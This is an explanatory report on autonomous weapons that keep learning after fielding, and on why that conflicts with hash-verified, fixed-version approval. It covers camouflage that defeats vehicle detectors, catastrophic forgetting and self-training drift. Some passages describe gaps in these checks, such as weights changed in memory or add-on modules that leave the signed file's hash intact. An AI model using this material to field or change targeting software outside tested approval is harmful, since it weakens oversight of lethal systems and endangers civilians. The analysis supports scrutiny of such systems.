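# On-platform learning and fixed-version approval of autonomous weapons

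## What is a fixed-version approval, and why can a learning weapon not match it?

Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, defines an autonomous weapon system as a weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the standard view and find much the same idea at the International Committee of the Red Cross, at Human Rights Watch and among many states. The definition covers missile interceptors that have existed for decades and, on Lundgren and Wood's reading, landmines. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) adds the Israeli Harpy, a drone that from the early 1990s could detect and destroy enemy radars by itself. It also describes the V2U, a Russian loitering munition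 (a drone that circles until it finds something to hit) that can reportedly use AI to pick and attack targets with no operator involved. The directive governs such weapons from design and testing through to use, according to the annotated text from CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank.

Autonomy does not require learning; a landmine, for example, is triggered by a pressure plate. But many newer weapons run software produced by machine learning, and militaries approve it much as they approve other software. They test and review one version, then approve that version for use. A weapon that keeps learning in the field produces new versions of its software, which nobody has tested and which the approval does not strictly cover.

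### Model, weights, configuration, hash

A *model* is a program whose behaviour comes mainly from numbers set by a training process, called *weights*, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. An image detector small enough to run on a drone may have a few million weights. It takes in a camera frame as a grid of brightness values, combines those values with the weights by multiplication and addition, and outputs a list of boxes, each with a label and a score, such as "tank, 0.83". During training, developers feed in labelled images and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights until the scores are right. After that, the model can run for years without any change to its weights.

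The *configuration* is everything besides the weights that shapes behaviour: the surrounding code, the list of object types the weapon may attack, its maps, any stored memory, and its thresholds. A threshold is the minimum score at which the software treats a detection as real. If two drones have identical weights but one has its threshold at 0.80 and the other at 0.90, only the first will treat that 0.83 as a real detection.

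A *hash* is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common choice, turns a file of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3, although the two words differ by only one bit. Cryptographers designed SHA-256 so that nobody should be able to construct two different files with the same hash. People can therefore compare two copies of a model with millions of weights by comparing two lines of text.

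### Approving one version

A *fixed-version approval* is permission to field one exact set of weights and configuration, identified by its hash. Armed forces publish little about how they handle this in practice, and the details surely differ, but the logic is that of any careful software release:

1. Developers stop training and pack the weights and configuration into a release that nobody may edit any more.
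2. Testers run that release in simulation, on recorded sensor data and on a range. Lawyers and officials review the results.
3. The approving authority records the hash of the release and signs it. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check, so a forger cannot quietly swap in another hash.
4. Before a mission, or at a maintenance check, a computer calculates the hash of the copy on the weapon and compares it with the signed one. If they agree, the weapon carries the approved version. If they don't, it carries something else, and the sensible response is to keep it on the ground.

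The hash comparison matters because it shows whether the test results apply to the fielded copy. Suppose the release makes no wrong identification in 3,000 independent trials. If its true error rate were $p$, the chance of this result would be $(1-p)^{3000}$, which drops below 5% once $p$ passes roughly 0.001. Testers can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 0.1%. That bound applies only to the weights and configuration they tested, under conditions like those of the trials. If the hashes match, the fielded copy has the same weights and configuration, so the bound applies to it under those conditions too.

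A match proves only that a copy is identical to the approved version. If that version has a flaw, every exact copy has the same flaw and passes the check. Checking the stored file also misses any changes to the weights in the computer's working memory, so a program could load the approved weights, alter them while running, and still pass. To prevent this, the check has to cover the running copy too, or the designers have to make it impossible for the program to overwrite its weights.

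### Tyres on tanks

A weapon that matches its approved version can still fail when the enemy changes tactics. *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, written by US Army officers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough and published by the Lieber Institute, describes a scenario that lawyers and technical experts discussed at a May 2025 symposium on the law of future warfare. The enemy puts tyres on its tanks, and the friendly force's sensors then fail to recognise the tanks as military objectives.

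Every weapon in this story still runs exactly the software that the testers approved, so it would pass its hash comparison, but it no longer finds tanks. Machine-learning researchers call the cause *distribution shift*, which means that the data a model receives in use differs from the data it was trained on. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), found that target-recognition software often identified tanks by their shape and height, and a tyre hung on a turret changes the shape. A modern neural network uses richer cues, but if no tank in its training images had tyres on it, the network may not have learned to ignore them.

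In the scenario, the trick leads to a software update. McKee and Colclough write that such updates should reach the field quickly, sometimes within hours, because the enemy will change its disguise again. But "update" can mean anything from editing one line in a settings file to letting the weapon rewrite its whole model.

### Seven ways to change a weapon in the field

From the shallowest to the deepest, the options are these:

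| Change | Data that goes in | What changes | Does the hash of the weights change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New target list | Orders or intelligence about what to attack | An entry in a configuration file | No |
| Changed threshold | A human judgement, or error rates from the field | One number in the configuration | No |
| Stored memory | Examples the weapon meets in use | A file of examples that the model consults | No, but the memory's own hash changes with every write |
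| Recalculated normalisation statistics | Recent sensor data, without labels | Averages and spreads inside the model | Yes, if the weapon saves them with the model |
| Small add-on module | A modest set of examples, usually with labels | New weights that sit beside the old ones | Not for the original file, but the full set of weights is new |
| Central retraining | Field recordings that people label away from the weapon | Any or all weights, once per release | Yes, to one new value that all the weapons share |
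| On-platform update of all weights | Each weapon's own experience, mostly without labels | Potentially every weight, on each weapon separately | Yes, to a different value on each weapon at each update |

A fixed-version approval covers the configuration as well as the weights. Strictly, then, any of the seven changes means the weapon no longer matches the approved package, even if the weights stay the same. An approver can leave some settings out of the package so that units can adjust them, which is convenient but carries its own risks.

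In the older kind of recognition software that SIPRI surveyed, the target list is a stored library of templates that a target either matches or doesn't, so an engineer could add a template of a tank with tyres. With a neural network, the list usually only specifies which of the model's existing categories the weapon may attack. "Tank" was already on it, and adding an entry does not help if the model cannot recognise a tank with tyres. SIPRI quotes a textbook definition by Nils Nilsson, under which a machine learns when it changes its structure, program or data so that its expected performance improves. Nilsson himself remarks that adding a record to a database hardly needs to be called learning.

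Changing the **threshold** is a cruder method that sometimes works. If tanks with tyres score 0.30 and the threshold is 0.50, lowering it to 0.25 means the system identifies them as tanks again. It also means the system misidentifies tractors and lorries that score between 0.25 and 0.50 as tanks.

**Stored memory** lets a machine accumulate experience while its weights stay frozen. *Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI* (Singh, Pancholi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind for robots. The work comes from a company, Skylark Labs, with co-authors at Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley, and its intended uses include defence. All the trained parts are frozen before deployment. The robot also has a library of "capsules", each a compact record of one skill and the situation it suits. When given a task, the robot retrieves the nearest capsule and adjusts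 it geometrically to fit the scene.

The software uses two signals to detect that a situation is at the edge of what it has learned: a drop in the frozen model's confidence and a growing distance to the nearest stored capsule. If the robot succeeds anyway and the system verifies the success, the system adds the episode to the library as a new capsule. This takes one pass through the model and one write to memory, with no human label. On a stream of varied tasks, action success rose from 74.0% to 87.9%. The test machines were a robot arm, two kinds of legged robot, a quadrotor and an off-road vehicle. None was a weapon, and the physical robots trained on the company's own data, so the figures are better evidence of whether the mechanism works than of how it would perform in combat.

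If a weapon built on this pattern only just recognised a tank half covered in tyres, it could store that success. It could not learn this way from a fully covered tank that it flew past, because it would have no success to store. Singh and colleagues put correction from detected field failures outside their paper's scope.

**Normalisation statistics** are averages that many image models use to rescale their internal signals. The model subtracts a mean and divides by a spread, both measured in training: $x' = (x-\mu)/\sigma$. Suppose that in training $\mu$ was 10 and $\sigma$ was 2, and that the outline of a tank produced a reading of 14, which rescales to +2. Fog lowers every reading by 4, so the outline now produces 10, which rescales to 0, the same as background. If the mean is recalculated from the last few hundred frames, it falls to 6 and the outline rescales to +2 again. This method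 needs no labelled data and is close to ideal for fog, but it does very little for tyres, because they alter one kind of object and leave the averages of the scene roughly unchanged.

The statistics are normally stored in the same file as the weights, so saving new ones changes the hash. Some methods recalculate them for each batch of images without saving them. The stored file then still matches the approved hash even though the running model behaves differently, so the file check again fails to detect the change.

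An **add-on module** leaves the original weights $W$ unchanged and adds a small learned correction. In LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common method, the layer computes with $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are two thin tables of numbers. A layer of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million weights, but a rank-8 correction needs only 65,536 new numbers, or 0.4% as many. A technician with some labelled pictures of disguised tanks might train one quickly. The original file keeps its hash, so an inspector who checks only that file will find an approved model, even though a second file that was absent at the tests now alters its output.

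**Central retraining** is the usual way to deal with the tyres. Recordings come back from the front, people mark the disguised tanks as tanks, developers train a new version, testers test it and units install it. The datasets can be very large. Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage'*, reported that Enabled Intelligence would use 500,000 hours of such footage to train AI for drones. Retraining changes the hash, but to a single value that exists before the release goes out, so an approver can sign it.

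*On-platform learning*, also called *online* or *in situ* learning, means that the weapon itself changes its model using data it meets in use. It can change a few weights or all of them, and updating all of them is the deepest change on the list. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) treats periodic retraining and online learning together because either can change the system after deployment, and it calls for monitoring, periodic re-testing and careful configuration control. That seems right as far as it goes, but the timing of the re-test matters for approval. Centrally retrained weights can be re-tested before they reach a weapon, whereas weights learned on-platform are already running when anyone first has the chance to test them.

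### How a model updates itself, and who supplies the answers

Nearly all training of neural networks, in a data centre or on a drone, repeats one small step:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla L(w_{\text{old}})$$

Here $w$ are the model's weights. $L$ is the *loss*, a number that is large when the model's outputs are wrong and small when they are right. The *gradient* $\nabla L$ has one entry per weight, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Subtracting the gradient therefore moves every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The *step size* $\eta$ sets how far the weights move.

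A toy detector with a single adjustable weight shows how learning works. The weight starts at 1.00, a tank disguised with tyres produces an input of 2, and the detector gives the tank a score of 0.30. Someone supplies the correct answer, "tank", which counts as 1. For the usual loss, the gradient is the score minus the answer, times the input, which gives $(0.30 - 1)\times 2 = -1.4$. With a step size of 0.1, the weight rises to 1.14, and the same tank now scores 0.36. After a few more steps, the detector recognises the tank despite the tyres.

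SIPRI sorts machine learning methods by the feedback they need. Supervised learning needs right answers, reinforcement learning needs a reward, and unsupervised learning needs only patterns in raw data, but its results were the least mature in 2017. An isolated drone has no one to label its camera frames, so the loss has to come from another source.

The easiest substitute for the correct answer is the model's own best guess, which the software then trains on. In the toy case, the score of 0.30 is below one half, so the guess is "not a tank", which counts as 0. The gradient becomes $(0.30 - 0)\times 2 = 0.6$, the weight falls to 0.94, and the tank's score drops to 0.28, which makes the mistake worse. A related family of methods, test-time adaptation, often trains the model to be more confident in whatever it already predicts, which would also lower a score of 0.30. Both approaches can help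 when the model is mostly right and slightly off, but they do harm when the enemy has deliberately caused it to guess wrong.

Agreement between observations is a better source of labels. If a drone recognises a tank from its bare side and keeps it in view as it turns to show a side covered in tyres, it can label the later frames "tank" with some justification. Similarly, a thermal camera that detects a hot engine can supply labels for the daylight camera's images. These labels are only as reliable as the observation they started from. If the model mistook a tractor for a tank in the first frame, the weapon will collect many images of the tractor labelled "tank".

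Models can also learn without labels by predicting a hidden part of an image or the next frame of a video, because the footage itself contains the right answer. This teaches a model a good deal about what the terrain looks like, but not which objects are military objectives, because that information is not in the pixels.

The outcome of an attack could also serve as a reward. A one-way munition destroys itself and anything it might have learned, unless it transmits first. A reusable drone can detect that something burned, but not always what it was or whether striking it was lawful. Neither gets any feedback about the tanks it failed to detect. The remaining option is for an operator to correct the weapon when there is a radio link. Singh and colleagues assume that roughly this kind of help is available in the field, but only occasionally, as a human demonstration or a spike on a sensor.

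So the learning rule is simple and the difficulty lies in $L$. This also affects approval, because to judge in advance what a learning weapon will become, a reviewer would have to know its starting weights, the learning rule, every scene it will meet (many of which the enemy chooses), and the answer it will assign to each.

### Fifty drones, thirty days

Suppose 50 drones leave the depot with the same approved weights, and each updates its own model once a day. After the first day, none of the 50 models matches the signed hash, and no two match each other because each drone has learned from different data. After 30 days the fleet has produced $50 \times 30 = 1{,}500$ unapproved versions.

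Only 50 of these versions are in use on the last day. The drones have overwritten the other 1,450 unless someone arranged to save them, so someone investigating why drone 17 hit the wrong vehicle on day 12 may have no copy of the software it was running. Re-testing also cannot keep up with the changes. If one test campaign takes two weeks (an invented and perhaps generous figure), testing all 1,500 versions in sequence would take about 58 years. Testing just the 50 current versions would take almost two years, and they will have changed again by the next evening.

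Other arrangements give very different counts. A central team that releases a new version every week produces four in the same month, and one that releases daily produces 30, each shared by all 50 drones. In *federated learning*, each drone calculates an update from its own data, a server averages the updates, and all the drones receive the same result. One round a day also produces 30 versions, although the training data never leaves the drones. High counts result more from weapons not sharing their changes than from frequent updates.

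A hash check cannot be relaxed to accept versions close to the approved one, because a hash does not measure how much the weights have changed. An update that alters the last digit of one weight fails the check just as an update that has taught the drone to attack ambulances does. A failed check therefore shows only that the test evidence is about a different set of weights, not that the new version is dangerous. Engineers could measure the distance between the weights directly, but a small change spread over millions of weights can change the output for particular images, and there is no general method for working out behaviour from the weights.

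Lundgren and Wood conclude from this that systems that learn in real time and may alter their own program almost certainly cannot go through the testing and verification a weapon needs before a military may field it. They make this claim in a paper about definitions and rely on other authors' work for it, so it is better evidence of what specialists believe than of whether they are right. The claim is true of fixed-version approval almost by definition, because the procedure needs a version that does not change. It is much less clear whether the claim is true of every possible way of testing, and the answer probably depends on how much the weapon is free to change.

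Engineers with no stake in weapons describe the same trade-off. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) expects that models will still be trained on the ground in the near term, with the onboard software only running them, because this leaves ample time to test before deployment. Training on board would reduce that testing, and mission safety would then depend heavily on watchdog programs and guardrails. A spacecraft is about as isolated as a drone under jamming, but it has no enemy painting objects to confuse it.

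### Does any fielded weapon learn on the platform?

As of late 2026 there is no well-documented public case of a fielded weapon that changes its own weights in use.

The broadest survey, by SIPRI, dates from 2017. Its dataset covered 381 military systems, 175 of them armed, and at least 154 used autonomy somewhere in targeting. The report states that target-recognition software could not learn new target signatures once deployed. It also found that machine learning of any kind in weapons was still confined to experimental research. One reason it gave was that a system whose learning has not been frozen might learn something its makers never intended.

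Half of that picture is out of date. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) reports that a growing number of deployed weapons already use machine learning, including uncrewed aircraft, boats and submarines. But a weapon can contain a trained model that no longer learns, and the plain reading of most such reports is that the weapon carries a trained detector with frozen weights. Claims about the V2U's autonomy are strong, but even there Just Security's account describes AI that perceives, selects and engages, and does not mention a model that changes between flights.

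Thomas (2026), in *Synthetic and federated training*, wrote in July 2026 that militaries are increasingly considering real-time battlefield learning for drones as they try to counter new threats. The public record does not show that any military has fielded it, but this is only weak evidence that none has. A military with a weapon that adapts in flight would have good reasons not to disclose it, and SIPRI's researchers already had trouble verifying data on many of the much simpler systems of 2017.

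Much of what sounds like on-platform learning is fast central retraining. News that drones "learn from the battlefield" may mean only that footage goes to a company or a depot, where people and computers produce a new version and send it to the drones, possibly within the day. The 500,000 hours of Ukrainian footage are an example. The response to the tyres is probably another, since McKee and Colclough write of software updates and of retraining a previously reviewed system on new enemy tactics. The two kinds of learning differ in where the weights change. If they change at a depot, there is one new file with one new hash, and someone could test it before the drones fly with it, even if there is only an afternoon to do so.

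## What does a military gain from weapons that adapt in the field?

A weapon that adapts can keep finding its targets after the enemy, the weather or the terrain changes. The war in Ukraine gives plenty of reason to think this matters, but almost all of the evidence concerns models that people retrain away from the drones and then send to them as updates. That evidence supports on-platform learning only for weapons that such updates cannot reach in time, and there are fewer of those than discussions of jamming suggest.

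### How much accuracy a net or a new landscape can cost

During training, a recogniser learns any cue that separates tanks from everything else in its pictures, including cues that have little to do with being a tank. If most of the tanks in the pictures were green, it will treat green paint as evidence of a tank.

Suppose a toy recogniser adds 1.5 points for the outline of a turret, 1 for tracks and 1 for green paint, then subtracts a fixed 1.5 so that an empty field scores low. An uncamouflaged green tank has a total of $z = 2$, which the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts to a score of 0.88. If the crew throws a net over the turret and paints the hull in white stripes, only the tracks still count, so $z$ falls to $-0.5$ and the score to 0.38.

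Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, measured how camouflage affects detection in photographs of real military vehicles. Most of the group work at TNO, a Dutch research institute. They trained a detector on 360 pictures of 15 vehicle types, none of them camouflaged, and then tested it on seven of those types with and without camouflage. They scored it by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and reflects how well a detector both locates vehicles and identifies their type. The detector scored 86.6 on bare vehicles and 56.8 on camouflaged ones. Foliage and netting lowered the score most because they break up the vehicle's outline. Multi-spectral camouflage, which changes the surface but leaves the shape visible, lowered it much less.

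The group then retrained the detector without using any real pictures of camouflaged vehicles. An image-editing model added branches, nets and camouflage patterns to the existing photographs, and people checked the automatically drawn boxes around the vehicles. With a quarter of the training mix edited, the score on real camouflage rose to 69.9. That recovered 13.1 of the 29.8 lost points, or 44%, and the detector did no worse on uncamouflaged vehicles. Even plain black bars drawn across the pictures raised the score to 62.6, presumably because they taught the detector to detect half-hidden vehicles, so part of the gain did not depend on realistic camouflage.

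Multi-spectral camouflage was the exception. The image editor drew it badly, and the retrained detector's score on it fell from 75.4 to 70.9. After the group tuned the editor on 14 real photographs of such camouflage, the score rose to 76.5, and to 79.8 with a larger share of edited pictures. So a few real examples from the field can improve a detector a lot.

These were close-up pictures taken from the ground, where the vehicle is easy to find and the hard part is telling one type from another. In *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), from Carnegie Mellon, the US Army Research Laboratory and Florida State University, used aerial photographs, which are closer to a drone's view. They trained detectors to find cars in Selwyn, New Zealand, and tested them on Utah. They then generated artificial Utah scenes,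 guided by real Utah images labeled only as containing a car or not. With these scenes, the widely used detector YOLOv8 went from 62.9 to 75.4 on a related precision score, and three others gained between 5.6 and 16.3 points. The yes-or-no labels seem to have mattered, since the published methods that the group tried without any Utah labels did worse than the unadapted detector.

Thermal cameras have the same problem. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) describes how infrared drone footage varies substantially within and between collections, partly because of differences in weather, place and time of day.

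Adaptation can therefore recover a useful part of a large loss. But both groups ran their generative models on workstation or data-centre graphics cards, used human labels or checks, and produced one new detector. They therefore measured the benefit of central retraining.

### Who changes what in Ukraine, and how fast

The tyres on the imaginary tanks resemble those that Russian crews laid on the wings of parked aircraft in 2023. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, later said that many computer vision models have trouble recognising a plane with tyres on top, according to the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL.

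More recently, Russian forces have painted military trucks in zebra stripes, apparently to confuse the software on Ukrainian attack drones, and a truck with black-and-white swirls appeared soon afterwards. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas, told RFE/RL that a classifier would need retraining on thousands of pictures of the new paint, and that the Russians could then simply repaint. He was reasoning from how such models work, and nobody has published measurements of the stripes' effect on a drone's hit rate. The Dutch experiment suggests that the pictures need not all be real photographs, so a team could start retraining on edited ones as soon as it had seen the pattern, though it would probably not recover all the lost accuracy.

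The retraining happens away from the drones, and people still have to do it. *Smart weapons*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes a platform called Avengers Labs, where companies train models on 5 million labelled battlefield frames, with new footage arriving all the time. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from CSIS, a Washington think tank, reports that many Ukrainian companies prefer small models trained on small datasets, partly because they can retrain them quickly and run them on cheap chips. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, from the Institute for the Study of War, lists modifying and training the model for new environments among the tasks still left to the drone's operator.

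How long adaptation takes is harder to establish. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-innovation initiative, told RFE/RL that Ukraine was continuously adapting to new camouflage but would not discuss specifics.

Better timings exist for software patches and hardware. In *Inside Ukraine's Battlefield Innovation Loop*, Buchatskiy and Honcharuk (2026), of the Snake Island Institute, a defence analysis centre in Kyiv, describe a platoon commander who films a failing ground robot for 15 seconds, sends the clip to the manufacturer over a messaging app and, in ideal conditions, gets a patch or a modified part within days. The quickest companies send software updates over the air and have engineers in direct contact with front-line units. Slower ones, often those that sell mainly to Western governments, build in batches whose design stays locked for months. Buchatskiy and Honcharuk don't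 say how often such a patch contains a retrained model.

*Fighting flight* quotes a Major Tolstoluzhsky, who says jamming or drone practice changes significantly every eight to twelve weeks. Much of the contest between jammers and drones consists of moving to frequencies the other side isn't jamming yet. GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* describes Ukrainian radio firmware that detects jamming and switches channels by itself. The firmware adapts within a single flight without learning. Programmers wrote the switching rule beforehand, so testers can try it against every channel before the drone leaves.

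Other changes need a workshop. Russia introduced drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable in 2024, and Ukraine then adopted them too, according to International Policy Digest. A jammer cannot block a signal that travels along a cable, but the cable adds weight. Fitting one to Russia's Molniya drone would reduce the drone's range and the size of its warhead, according to Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist cited by the Institute for the Study of War. Russian developers have also modified some Molniyas to work as motherships, which changes tactics as well as equipment. Russia has also mounted jammers on the back of some Shahed-type attack drones to disrupt the interceptors that chase them, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia is bolting jammers onto its Shahed drones*.

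When people cite the pace of the war as a reason for weapons that learn, they often count new radios, airframes and ways of using them. A recogniser cannot change any of these, or add a cable to a drone, by updating its weights. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chairman of Ukraine's Artificial Intelligence Committee, doubts that the pace of invention decides much. He told The Strategist, an Australian outlet, that the real competition was in "the ability to produce more".

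### How often is the model out of date?

A small calculation shows how much speed is worth. Suppose the enemy changes its countermeasures every $A$ days, and that a tested update reaches the weapons $R$ days after each change. If $R$ is smaller than $A$, the model is out of date for the first $R$ days of every cycle and current for the rest. If $R$ is as large as $A$ or larger, each update arrives after the enemy has moved on, and the model is never current. The share of time it spends out of date is therefore

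$$s = \min(1, R/A).$$

The table uses $A = 30$. Its last column shows the average over time of the Dutch scores, which are 69.9 for a model retrained on the enemy's current camouflage and 56.8 for one that isn't.

| Delay before a tested update arrives | Share of time out of date | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 100% | 56.8 |
| 7 days | 23% | 66.8 |
| Half a day | 1.7% | 69.7 |

Cutting central retraining from two months to a week gains 10 points, and cutting it from a week to half a day gains about 3 more. If central retraining can get down to half a day, a weapon that learned instantly and perfectly on its own would add only 0.2 points.

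The result depends heavily on $A$. With ten weeks between changes, roughly the interval Tolstoluzhsky describes for radios, a one-week update leaves the model out of date only 10% of the time. If the enemy repaints its trucks every three days, the same update always comes too late, and even a half-day update leaves the model out of date 17% of the time. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months* reports that Maria Berlinska, head of the Victory Drones project, said technology at the front can now change within several months. She was speaking of technology as a whole, so paint could still change much faster.

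The model is crude and overstates the harm of a slow update, especially when $R$ exceeds $A$. An army does not repaint all its trucks at once, so an old recogniser keeps some of its value after a change. Old disguises also come back, and a recogniser that has already trained on them can still identify them.

A more serious complication is that $R$ includes testing as well as collecting pictures, labelling them, training and delivery. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) points out that testing can take longer than a company needs to build the next version. Suppose a seven-day update consists of five days of testing and two days of everything else (the figures are invented but not unrealistic). A weapon that learns by itself avoids the five days because nobody tests the result. A central team that also skipped testing would deliver in two days, and the share of time out of date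 would fall from 23% to under 7%.

Most of the speed that on-platform learning seems to offer in this example therefore comes from skipping the tests. A military willing to take that risk could skip them at the depot instead, and would then have one untested version rather than fifty. A proposal published by the Modern War Institute at West Point would shorten the delay with less risk by placing small teams of industry engineers and military specialists inside front-line units, so that feedback reaches the designers immediately.

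### Weapons that no update can reach

All of this depends on updates reaching the weapon, and advocates of on-platform learning can object that in a serious war updates often can't get through. Jamming cuts the radio link, and some targets are far out of its range. A drone that encounters a new disguise while out of contact can use only what it has on board.

Much of what a jammed drone needs, however, is autonomy, which a frozen model can provide. Ukrainian drones can lock onto a target and continue the attack after jamming has cut the link, as Ukraine's Ministry of Defence explains. Others navigate without satellite signals by comparing the ground below with stored satellite pictures, as Ukrainska Pravda describes in *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics* (2026). Neither method requires the drone to change its weights. CSIS estimates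 that autonomous navigation raises the share of strikes that succeed from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. Its study is based on interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, some of whom have products to sell, but an improvement is plausible.

Even if a drone will be jammed in flight, its crew can still load a new model by cable before launch, so it needs to learn for itself only if something changes after take-off. Small attack drones have very little time to do this. Their software typically steers the last 100 to 1,000 metres, according to Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*, which takes 5 to 50 seconds at an assumed 20 metres per second.

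Loitering weapons stay in the air longer. The radar-hunting Harpy can circle for up to nine hours, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. If a weapon that finds vehicles with a camera flew that long after taking off with a current model, and the enemy changed its vehicles' disguise every 30 days, the chance of a change during the flight would be 9 hours out of 720, or 1.25%.

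Developers can anticipate how weather, light and terrain might change during a nine-hour flight, so they can train a model for those conditions before launch and it doesn't need to learn them in flight. The Ukrainian government's Brave1 Dataroom, where companies train models to intercept aerial targets, already holds footage from different weather, times of day and sensors.

An advocate can reasonably object that the 1.25% is a yearly average that assumes the enemy's changes come at random. A competent enemy would save its best disguise for the day of a large attack, when every drone in the air would have an outdated model at once. The first drones to meet the disguise might learn to see through it and pass the correction to the others over short-range links, even with no connection home. This is the most persuasive use of on-platform learning within a single mission. It is also technically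 demanding, as CSIS found that swarming in Ukraine was still at the stage of small experiments in early 2025.

The advocate can also point out that Ukraine may be an easy test. Yurii Fedorenko, who commands a Ukrainian drone brigade, warned in September 2026 that his country needs an alternative to Starlink, the satellite network that many of its strike crews depend on, UNITED24 Media reported. Without Starlink, crews could still load updates by hand, but footage and new models would move more slowly to and from the front. Distances are greater in the Pacific, and Buchatskiy and Honcharuk expect China to match the speed of American innovation, which Russia has not done with Ukraine's. In the model, $A$ would shrink while $R$ grew.

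The argument for learning in the field is strongest for weapons that spend a long time away from base. A large uncrewed submarine may spend weeks or months at sea. Suppose it leaves on a 60-day patrol with a current model, and the enemy changes something every 30 days. On average, the first change comes 15 days into the patrol. Without updates, the model is out of date for the remaining 45 days, or 75% of the patrol.

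Even in these conditions, a slow connection can be enough to update a weapon's model. A detector with 3 million weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 24 million bits. A link of 10,000 bits per second could deliver it in 40 minutes, and an add-on module or a changed threshold would take far less time. A vessel that comes up once a week to receive orders could receive a tested model too. Only a weapon that must stay silent for the whole patrol, or whose link the enemy blocks completely, has to rely on its old model and whatever it can learn on its own, with no operator to correct its errors.

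## What can go wrong when a weapon learns in the field?

A submarine on silent patrol has the strongest reason to learn on its own, but any mistake in what it learned would also go uncorrected the longest. A model can lower its training loss while getting worse at recognising targets. The public experiments on such failures were done in laboratories with detectors of drones, cars and everyday objects. They are good evidence of how each failure happens, but not of how often it would happen in combat.

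### Forgetting

A network keeps everything it has learned in the same weights, so an update that teaches it one thing can undo something it learned earlier. Researchers call a large loss of this kind *catastrophic forgetting*, and it can happen even when every label is correct.

The toy recogniser adds 1.5 points for a turret, 1 for tracks and 1 for green paint, then subtracts 1.5. A green tractor on tracks has a total of 0.5 and a score of 0.62, so the weapon mistakes it for a tank. Suppose the weapon then spends a week over farmland, and an operator corrects this mistake every time. Each correction lowers the points for tracks and for paint and raises the fixed deduction, all by the same amount. Once each has moved by 0.75, the tractor's total is $0.25 + 0.25 - 2.25 = -1.75$ and its score is 0.15, so the weapon no longer mistakes it for a tank. But an ordinary green tank now has a total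 of $-0.25$, and its score has dropped from 0.88 to 0.44, so the weapon no longer recognises it either. The operator's corrections were right, but the weapon met no tanks that week. A few tanks among the tractors would have raised the points for the turret.

Nguyen, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag produced the same effect in a detector that finds drones in thermal video (*Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Thermal Anti-UAV Detection*, 2026). They trained it on three collections of footage in turn. The first shows mostly medium-sized and small drones. In the last, 87.9% of the drones are tiny and none are large. After each stage, they tested the detector on the first collection and measured its mean average precision on a scale from 0 to 1.

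The score was 0.673 after the first stage, 0.640 after the second and 0.068 after the third. On large drones it fell from 0.494 to zero almost immediately. The detector gained very little in return, as its score on the new, tiny drones never rose above 0.083. In the second stage, the team had used *distillation*, which penalised the detector when its outputs differed from those of a frozen earlier copy. That may be why the score fell so little then, but the team didn't run the second stage without distillation to check.

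The weights barely moved during the damaging stage. Their cosine similarity before and after, which is 1 for weights that point in exactly the same direction, was 0.987. In the second stage, which did little harm, it was 0.935. A limit on how far the weights may move would therefore have been more likely to block the less harmful update than the damaging one. The team suspects the detector lost large drones mainly because nothing in the new footage rewarded it for finding them.

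The usual remedy is *replay*, which mixes some old examples into the new training data. When Nguyen and colleagues replayed 300 old images, spread evenly over four sizes of drone, the loss shrank from 0.605 to 0.311, or to 0.221 if they picked the images at random within each size. These were single runs. In *Learning on the Fly* (2026), Nae, Barbu and colleagues trained a detector small enough for an indoor drone to recognize five kinds of object, one after another. When they replayed 5% of the old images, precision on the earlier objects fell by about 5 to 12 points, depending on how they chose the images. When they replayed 25%, precision did not fall. *IncSAR* (2024) reports a performance drop of 0.78% on a public set of radar images of military vehicles, compared with 3.05% for a rival method.

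So engineers can greatly reduce forgetting, and a weapon could easily store a few hundred old images. But all these experiments used reliable labels, which a weapon learning on its own does not have.

### Training on its own guesses

If a weapon trains on its own best guesses and misses a tank, the training lowers the score it gives that tank. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors that move from one setting to another, explains why this can get worse with every round. The model trains on the guesses it is most confident about, which raises its confidence in similar guesses, so it picks more of them in the next round. Nothing corrects an error the model is confident about, because no information enters from outside.

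*Large Self-Supervised Models Bridge the Gap in Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (2025) reports tests of detectors adapted from one collection of driving images to another. One detector spent its first 25,000 training steps on labels from a separate, much larger model and reached a score of 43.3 out of 100. It then switched to labels from a running average of its own recent versions, and its score fell steadily. A detector that kept using the larger model's labels reached 47.8. One that alternated between the two sources reached 47.3, so using outside labels half of the time was enough to prevent the decline.

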